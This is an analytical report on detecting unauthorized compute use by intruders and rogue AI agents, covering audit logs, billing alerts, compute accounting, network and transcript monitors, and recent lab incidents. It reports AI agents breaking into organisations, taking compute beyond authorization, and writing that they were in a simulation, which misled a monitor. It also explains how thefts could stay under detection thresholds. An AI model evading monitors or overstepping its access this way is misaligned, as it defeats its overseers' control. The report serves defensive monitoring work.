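*The AI Risk Spectrum* argues that once a model can replicate reliably, monitoring its requests and shutting down servers become ineffective. That seems too strong, because shutting down a server still ends the copies running on it and may lead investigators to other copies that shared accounts or addresses with them. The argument is convincing only for copies that are well separated and can pay for replacements faster than people find them.

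### Can human dwell times be carried over to agents?

The best evidence for shorter times before detection is METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which says that agents in early 2026 couldn't hide a rogue deployment "of significant scale" from an active investigation, or keep one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. The agents also made obvious mistakes. Some, for example, encoded suspicious commands in ways that made the commands stand out more. The best internal Anthropic models scored close to chance when METR asked them to distinguish effective strategies for evading the company's monitoring from ineffective ones.

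METR's conclusion covers only what happens after a company starts investigating, so it is better evidence about containment than about how soon someone becomes suspicious. It puts little limit on how long unauthorized use could continue before an investigation. OpenAI's first message board, for example, ran for about 40 days after staff first saw it.

METR's assessment is also about nine months old, and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* cites METR's estimate that the length of tasks agents can complete doubles roughly every four months, which would mean more than a fourfold increase since the assessment. Stealth may not improve at the same rate, because METR found that agents were much weaker at skills where they couldn't make many attempts and get quick feedback. The companies could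 also redact non-public information, and METR noted redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions.

An agent's speed can shorten or lengthen its dwell time. Suppose each forbidden action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing whoever takes it. A person who takes 20 such actions a day would go undetected for 500 days on average, and an agent that takes 1,000 a day would go undetected for only 10. Human dwell times would then be far too long to use as estimates for agents, although both would take the same number of forbidden actions on average before being caught. But an agent can also react to signs of an investigation within seconds, and it can do a lot between an alert on Friday night and someone reading it on Monday.

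Valid access is a better reason to expect long dwell times, since the median was 122 days for both spies and North Korean IT workers. But those people used hardly any compute, so their dwell times can only inform a. Estimates of k should draw on thefts that used a lot of compute, such as the three-week theft from METR.

Heavy and irregular AI workloads could lengthen the delay more than anything else, since an agent can hide a larger theft where normal usage varies more. Eight busy B300s would be hard to explain at an ordinary company, but at an AI company they might pass for one of hundreds of experiments. The model's estimate of 1.2 days for 1,000 processors may therefore be reasonable for a company that has never used GPUs and much too short for one that trains AI models.

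Agents may also stop using the compute long before anyone notices. When agents have broken rules, they have mostly done so to complete a task, and METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. 80,000 Hours describes a case in which Opus 4.6 found that its assigned account had run out of credits, so it searched online for a free AI model and used that instead. An agent that takes extra compute to complete a task will probably need it only until the task ends. If an agent ran its own copy of Kimi K3 on eight processors for 34 hours, about as long as the longest Anthropic test run that involved break-ins, it would use only about 11 processor-days, however long the company took to find out.

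## Records and alarms that would shorten the delay

An owner needs some records that arrive within minutes and others that go back for years. An agent that needs extra processors for a day and a half will finish before a slow alarm goes off, while a thief who takes a little computing time each day may show up only in months of records.

| Record | What it shows | How soon it arrives | What it can't show | Common false alarms |
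|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit log | Who created machines, raised quotas or changed settings | About 5 minutes on AWS | What a machine is running | Automated tools that create machines in bulk |
| Spending data | Unusual charges | Minutes to two and a half days | Use of machines the owner has already paid for | Product launches and large projects |
| Compute accounting | Processor time without an approved job | A day for a large theft, months for a small one | Misuse inside an approved job | Crashed or mislabelled jobs |
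| Processor load and power | How hard the machines are working | Seconds | Who ordered the work, and whether they had permission | Busy but legitimate jobs |
| Egress traffic | Connections to outside addresses | Seconds to minutes | Work that stays inside the network | Software updates, backups and new services |
| Identity records | Who signed in, and from where | Usually minutes | Misuse by someone with a valid login | Travel and new laptops |
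| Agent transcripts | An agent's commands and stated reasoning | During the run, if a monitor reads them | What happens outside the agent's session | Tests that ask an agent to attack something |

### Audit logs and quota requests

Entries in CloudTrail, AWS's audit log, appear about five minutes after the action on average, according to AWS's *How CloudTrail works*, though AWS doesn't guarantee this. In the November 2025 campaign, an automatic response to the log could therefore have begun at about the time the miners started.

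The log covers actions such as creating a machine, but customers have to turn on the more detailed records of what happens to their data. They also have to turn on, and pay for, a feature that flags rates of requests or errors that are unusual for the account. An intruder who keeps trying to create machines after the quota runs out would cause the kind of jump in errors this feature is meant to detect.

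Automation causes many of the false alarms. A single request to set up a group of resources can produce dozens of further log entries for commands that no person typed. CloudTrail marks the actions that an AWS service took on a user's behalf, which helps an analyst exclude them.

Quota increases may be the most useful entries, because they can appear before any compute has been taken. Microsoft advises customers to look for several increases in a short time, increases across several regions, and increases in regions they don't normally use. It also recommends limiting unused quota. A company that asks for more machines once a year can have someone check every request, but the same alert would soon become routine at an AI developer that asks every week.

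### Spending alerts and the delay in billing data

Spending alerts can't detect misuse until the billing data arrives. AWS runs its cost anomaly detection about three times a day on data that can be up to 24 hours old. Microsoft's *Identify anomalies and unexpected changes in cost* describes a slower system, which compares each day's usage with a forecast from the previous 60 days but runs 36 hours after the day ends. In Microsoft's system, misuse that starts at midnight can run for 60 hours before the first check, and ten GPU machines at $32.77 an hour each would cost about $19,700 in that time.

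Part of the delay comes from waiting for a full day of charges, since a partial day looks low next to a complete one. AWS (2025) reduced this wait by comparing the latest 24 hours with equivalent 24-hour periods from earlier days. The comparison also accounts for workloads that are busy in the morning and quiet in the evening, which should reduce false alarms.

Google has gone further for AI services by announcing spending caps that take effect within minutes of a customer reaching the limit (Nambi, 2026, *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls*). The caps are fast because they use estimated costs at list prices instead of waiting for actual charges. Such a cap would suit a victim like the startup in Mexico.

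But the caps cover only four services, and Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* warns that they don't pause machines and storage that are already running. They would do little against an intruder who rents GPU machines to mine cryptocurrency. A cap also cuts off the owner's product along with the thief, and it resets at the start of the next month, when the thief can start again if nobody has cancelled the stolen key.

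Spending alerts can also have gaps that a customer wouldn't expect. AWS's anomaly detection leaves out models from other companies, including Anthropic's Claude models on Bedrock, because their charges go through AWS's marketplace. Customers have to set up a separate budget to get alerts for those models. The tool also needs ten days of history before it can detect anomalies in a newly subscribed service, so a thief who turns on something the victim has never used could go ten days without triggering an alert. A simpler rule that reports any charge for a service the company doesn't use doesn't need this history.

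An alert may not make the cause obvious. AWS gives the example of a $1,000 anomaly made up of 20 increases of about $50 each. Its tool lists at most ten causes, which would explain only about half of the total.

### Compute accounting

When the owner has already paid for the machines, compute accounting can replace the bill as a way to spot unauthorized use. Each day the operator compares the processor time the machines delivered with the time approved jobs account for. The difference is unexplained use, and there will always be some because jobs crash, engineers run quick tests and people enter the wrong project code.

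Suppose a cluster has 10,000 processors, and its unexplained use has a known average and a daily standard deviation of 100 processor-days. A thief takes 50 processors, which is half a percent of the cluster but enough for six copies of Kimi K3 on B300s. The theft adds only half a standard deviation to each day's unexplained use, so nobody would notice it on any single day.

Over n days the theft adds up to 50n processor-days. If each day's error is independent of the others, the random variation in the total grows more slowly, to 100√n. Measured in standard deviations, the excess is

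50n / (100√n) = √n / 2.

If a thief takes 50 processor-days each day and normal daily use has a standard deviation of 100 processor-days, total use rises four standard deviations above its expected level after 64 days, when the thief has taken 3,200 processor-days. Chance alone would produce so large an excess in only about one check in 30,000. If the operator halves the daily variation to 50 processor-days, the excess reaches four standard deviations after 16 days, when the thief has taken 800 processor-days.

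Both assumptions in this example are generous to the operator. A project mislabeled on Monday will probably still be mislabeled on Tuesday. If the correlation between errors is 0.5 from one day to the next and halves with each additional day, the 64 days become about 190.

The operator also has to estimate the baseline from past records, and any theft that began before those records will be counted as part of it. With a year of theft-free records, detection takes about 78 days instead of 64. With only 64 days of them, the excess never quite reaches four standard deviations, however long the theft lasts, because the uncertainty in the baseline doesn't shrink.

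An operator can reduce the variation without buying equipment by recording each team's use separately. If ten teams contribute equally and independently to the unexplained use, each team's figure has a standard deviation of about 32 processor-days a day. A theft of 50 processors under one team's name then reaches four standard deviations in about a week. The operator should still watch the cluster's total, since a theft of five processors from each team would be much harder to see in the separate records.

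Compute accounting can't detect a user or agent that does unapproved work inside an approved job, as OpenAI's agents did. It also depends on people describing their jobs truthfully. A researcher who labels a cryptocurrency mining job as a simulation will go unnoticed unless someone compares the description with what the job runs.

### Processor load and power

Load readings arrive within seconds and are easy to collect, but an alarm set at a simple load threshold works badly. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *CryptoGuard*, ran ordinary server programs next to miners that limited their own processor use. The miners' load looked similar to that of the ordinary programs, and was sometimes lower.

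Park and colleagues' detector instead looks at system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file or give up the processor for a moment. It first checks each machine for suspicious patterns, then examines individual programs on the machines it flags. They tested it with 123 samples of real mining malware on 50 virtual machines. Its average F1 score, which combines the share of miners caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 96% for machines and 92% for programs. Monitoring used 0.06% of each machine's processor time.

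These results probably overstate how well the detector would work on a new miner. For the machine-level check, the researchers trained the detector on the first 168 seconds of each recording and tested it on the last 90 seconds, so it had already seen the same malware in the same setting. The malware samples date from 2021, and 100 of the 123 belong to one family. The legitimate programs were five common kinds of server software under artificial load, which is much less varied than what runs in a real cloud.

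Half of the machines in the test data were infected with a miner. The detector wrongly flagged between 1% and 6% of the clean ones, depending on its version. This matters little at that infection rate, but a company with 10,000 clean machines would get between 100 and 600 false alarms from one round of checks.

Power and temperature readings may help distinguish kinds of GPU work. *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* (2026) reports 20 measurements, taken ten times a second, from an Nvidia L40S GPU under conditions that included training, inference (running a finished AI model) and a stand-in for mining. One workload drew extra power at maximum clock speed while the GPU reported that its cores were idle, a pattern that, according to the paper, is unlike any legitimate work. Another workload, which copied data out, used less power than an idle GPU.

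The experiment used one GPU with no other users, so the signatures might be less distinct on a shared machine. Detecting an unauthorized AI agent is a harder problem, because authorized and unauthorized copies of a model both run inference and there is no reason to expect their power readings to differ. The owner can only check whether the GPU should have been running a model at that time.

*Bit2Watt* (2026) points out that common power-monitoring tools, designed for running a data centre rather than catching an adversary, mostly report averages over time. Averages can hide a power surge that lasts a fraction of a second, but they are good enough to detect a large theft that lasts hours. Stealing the use of fifty processors out of 10,000 would add at most about half a percent to the power draw, and nothing if those processors would otherwise have been busy with authorized work.

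### Egress traffic

A connection to a mining pool is strong evidence of mining, but lists of known pools go out of date and most pools now offer encryption. In *CryptoCatch*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to recognise mining from the size and timing of encrypted packets. More than half of the mining packets in their data were between 105 and 110 bytes long, compared with fewer than one in ten normal packets.

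A classifier trained to tell mining traffic from normal traffic reached an F1 score of 0.99 on roughly equal amounts of each. Most of the mining traffic was recorded on a laboratory network, while the normal traffic came from a public 2017 dataset covering 25 users, so the classifier may have learned some differences between the networks that have nothing to do with mining.

The system's next step is more convincing. It contacts the suspicious address, identifies itself as a miner and checks whether the reply is one that a mining pool would give. In a separate test, 147 of 149 pool addresses answered. The other two were browser-mining services, which seem not to respond to clients without a registered account. Shi and colleagues report that this step brings false positives below 5%, compared with an industry average of about 30%.

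Methods for finding miners in web browsers have high reported accuracy, but they too are often vulnerable to disguise, according to *Dynamic Graph-based Fingerprinting of In-browser Cryptomining* (2025). For example, a miner can slow itself down or add pointless instructions.

None of these detectors would find an agent that runs copies of itself, because it has no pool to contact. AI developers would do better to block all outbound connections except those to a short list of approved addresses. A blocked attempt is then a useful alarm, because legitimate programs should rarely make one. Developers also need to monitor the approved services, since OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a package store they had permission to use.

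### Identity records

Intruders who use stolen passwords often leave traces when they log in. In the cases Microsoft investigated, intruders commonly signed in through proxy services, from unusual places or with unusual software. One group used the same scripting tool, with its default name, for every operation. Microsoft also suggests looking for logins from rented cloud machines that the customer doesn't own.

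A strange login is weak evidence on its own, because many honest people travel or buy new laptops. The evidence is much stronger when the same account then does something else out of character. Microsoft, for example, has an alert for an account that changes a machine quota after a risky login. A company can also require another proof of identity at that point, which takes an honest employee a minute and may stop an intruder completely.

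An insider or an AI agent with its own valid login may never trigger a location alert, but identity records can show what the account does. OpenAI's alert of 19 July 2026 came from unusual identity-related requests by roles connected with its package store.

Such records are less useful when many agents share a login. OpenAI had given many of its research workloads the same credential for the store, so the name on a request couldn't show which agent had made it. The company removed the shared credential from new workloads in early July. Compute accounting also needs separate identities, because processor time recorded under a group of agents can't be traced to a responsible person.

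### Transcripts

A transcript can reveal what an agent is trying to do before the agent has used much compute. AI companies have far too many transcripts for people to read, so another AI model usually has to read them first.

Anthropic tested several of its monitors on the transcripts of three incidents in which Claude broke into real organisations. One monitor, which reviews transcripts after the fact, flagged only about 1% of the actions in the most serious incident. Claude had written repeatedly that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to classify the actions as acceptable. When Anthropic removed the written reasoning and left only the instructions, commands and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

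Monitors should still use the reasoning. In another of the incidents, the same monitor raised a flag largely because Claude had noticed the harm and written about it. A company could run the monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, and have someone review any transcript that either run flags. This would roughly double the cost of monitoring and add some false alarms.

A different monitor, which approves or blocks an agent's actions one at a time, would have blocked 66% of the actions in one incident, 55% in another and only 7% in the third. Anthropic thinks the last figure may be low because that run closely resembled an ordinary security exercise. Anthropic doesn't use this monitor in cybersecurity tests because it would flag too much legitimate work.

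### Why accurate detectors still produce mostly false alarms

Suppose a company runs a million jobs, one of which is illicit, and uses a detector that catches 99% of illicit jobs and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest ones. The detector will probably catch the illicit job, but it will also flag about 1,000 honest jobs. If each alert takes 15 minutes to check, staff will need about 250 hours to check them all, and they may well stop checking carefully long before they reach the right one.

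Catching 100% of illicit jobs instead of 99% would barely help, but cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would reduce the 1,000 false alarms to 100. The best signals for rare misuse are therefore events that honest users hardly ever cause. OpenAI is adding tripwires based on deception, which can be as simple as planting a fake password that nobody has a reason to use.

The other remedy is to combine records. An illicit job is 990 times as likely as an honest one to trigger this detector (0.99 divided by 0.001). Before any alert, the odds that a given job is illicit are one to a million. Each independent alert multiplies the odds by 990:

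| Independent alerts on the same job | Odds that the job is illicit |
|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1,000,000 |
| One | About 1 to 1,000 |
| Two | About 1 to 1 |
| Three | About 970 to 1 |

Requiring two alerts lowers the chance of catching the thief only from 99% to 98%, and the 1,000 false alarms shrink to about one.

Requiring two detectors to agree before raising an alarm works well only if their errors are independent. A large, legitimate training run can raise the load, the power draw and the bill together, so three alerts about it are little more evidence of unauthorized use than one. If one detector flags 1,000 honest jobs and the other wrongly flags one honest job in 1,000, independent errors would leave about one false alarm. If a tenth of the jobs flagged by the first also trigger the second, there will be 100. It is better to combine signals that produce false alarms for different reasons,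 such as a job missing from the job list and a login from an unusual location.

Several independent records are also harder to distort than one. For example, a network log would have shown Claude's connections to the internet regardless of what Claude wrote about being in a simulation.

A strict rule that two records must agree lets a thief escape detection by evading only one of them. The detectors in the two mining studies offer a compromise by using a broad check to choose what to investigate and then looking for more specific evidence. Before it shuts down a suspicious program, Park and colleagues' system checks whether the program has also set itself to restart automatically or hidden itself in certain folders. If the second check finds nothing, the company can still keep the original alert in case another record later points to the same machine.

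### Who acts on an alert

An alert shortens the delay only if somebody acts on it. OpenAI's security tool raised one on 27 June 2026, and the staff on call let the test continue. Every alarm should therefore have a named owner who knows what the machines are supposed to be doing, and a deputy for weekends. Both should be allowed to stop the work without first finding a manager.

Under OpenAI's new rules, staff are expected to pause the activity behind a serious alert if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, the explanation for the scanning in June would have had to rule out misuse.

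By a rough calculation that counts only lost compute, pausing a job is worthwhile if at least one alert in 120 is real. Stopping a job on 1,000 processors for half an hour wastes about 21 processor-days, or $1,000 at Hyperstack's price of $48 per processor-day. Leaving a thief on the same processors for a 60-hour weekend costs about $120,000. A single alert from the detector in the example above falls well short of the one-in-120 threshold, but two independent alerts easily exceed it. A pause may cost more if the job loses work when it stops, and waiting does more harm if the agent is also attacking someone.

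Mandiant advises security teams to treat routine malware alerts as a high priority because a criminal group that breaks in may quickly hand its access to another. In such cases, Mandiant found that the median time to the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

### Long memories and repeated searches

Logs should be kept somewhat longer than the longest dwell time the owner thinks plausible. CloudTrail's standard history goes back 90 days. A year of logs would cover the whole intrusion in about 94% of Mandiant's 2025 cases, but not in BRICKSTORM cases with the average dwell time of 393 days. Three years of logs would have covered the 882-day dwell time at the University of Nebraska Medical Center.

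Mandiant recommends sending logs immediately to central storage, so that an intruder who wipes a server doesn't also wipe the evidence. The store should raise an alarm if a system stops sending logs. Mandiant also advises companies to test regularly that important systems produce the records they should, which would catch a firewall that nobody ever connected.

Old logs shorten the delay only when someone searches them again with new information, such as a newly published address, or with a better AI monitor. Suppose live alarms miss a case, and the company searches its records every 90 days, with a 70% chance of finding the case each time. On average, the first search then comes 45 days after the missed case, and the search that finds it comes after about 84 days.

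The 84-day figure depends on each search having an independent chance of success, but an identical search would miss the same things again. Anthropic could have repeated its July search many times without finding the January incident, because the search didn't cover the relevant transcripts. A company should list everywhere its agents run and everywhere their records go before it improves its search method.

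### What OpenAI and Anthropic have changed

Before the incidents, both companies monitored some of their agents, but with important gaps. OpenAI had mainly monitored the written reasoning of agents that its staff used for coding. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards for most evaluations.

OpenAI has extended its reasoning monitors to training and testing, and aims to cover every workload in which a model can use tools. The system should notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. The company is also collecting identity, network and machine-level records consistently across its research systems. It is building tools to stop all tests of a given kind at once, and working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers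 the page.

Anthropic's main change is a monitor that acts before a person does. When an agent in a high-risk test tries to break out or unexpectedly gets internet access, the monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts someone. Anthropic uses a similar monitor in some of its training, with changes meant to avoid teaching the model to evade it. It has also expanded its after-the-fact transcript reviews to cover most other internal use of agents. Its computing clusters now block outbound traffic by default.

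The early test results are good. Anthropic found that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in its incidents. OpenAI says its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. But both companies tested on incidents they had already studied, and Anthropic built its monitors in response to them. The results are therefore weaker evidence that these systems would catch an agent doing something new.

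Reviewers can still dismiss a correct alarm. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed valid warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives, and it is now tightening the rules for dismissing warnings. A company could measure this problem by occasionally inserting known cases of misuse among the real alerts and counting how often reviewers dismiss them.

Most of these measures are meant to detect break-outs, attacks and sabotage. An agent that quietly ran extra work on idle processors might do none of these, so the companies would also need good compute accounting to find it.

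### Costs and privacy

Monitoring takes money and staff time. AWS delivers one copy of the basic audit log for free, but customers pay to store it and pay extra for automatic analysis. Whether the likely loss justifies the expense depends on the owner. A small company can set a spending cap and an alert for new machines in an afternoon, and these alone could have greatly reduced several losses in the cloud cases. Full compute accounting makes more sense for an organisation with thousands of processors.

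Researchers may object that accounting for every job slows them down, especially when they want to try a quick idea. The scheduler can record most of the information automatically, and each person can have an allowance for unplanned work. The allowance has to stay small, because if 1,000 researchers could each use one processor without explanation, a thief could hide the use of up to 1,000 processors.

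Privacy is a more serious objection. Identity records show when people work and where they are, and transcripts and prompts can contain customers' secrets or an employee's personal questions. Staff may also see monitoring as punitive, as they did at the Federal Reserve Board. False alarms make this worse, since a detector that flags 1,000 legitimate jobs can lead to hundreds of innocent people being questioned. Years of stored logs would also be valuable to anyone who stole them.

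The records most useful against large thefts are among the least personal. Processor hours, charges and power readings don't show what anyone wrote. An owner can keep these for years, delete prompts and messages much sooner, and let staff open the contents only after another record has triggered an alarm. The owner can also log who reads the logs.

This compromise doesn't work as well for AI agents, because a monitor may have to read an agent's commands and reasoning all the time to be useful. In tests and training, where most of the known incidents happened, the transcripts should contain little personal information, so there is a strong case for monitoring all of them. The transcripts of an agent that answers an employee's email would contain more. The company could have an automated monitor read them and show a person only the passages it flags, but employees would still have to trust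 the company not to use the monitor for anything else.
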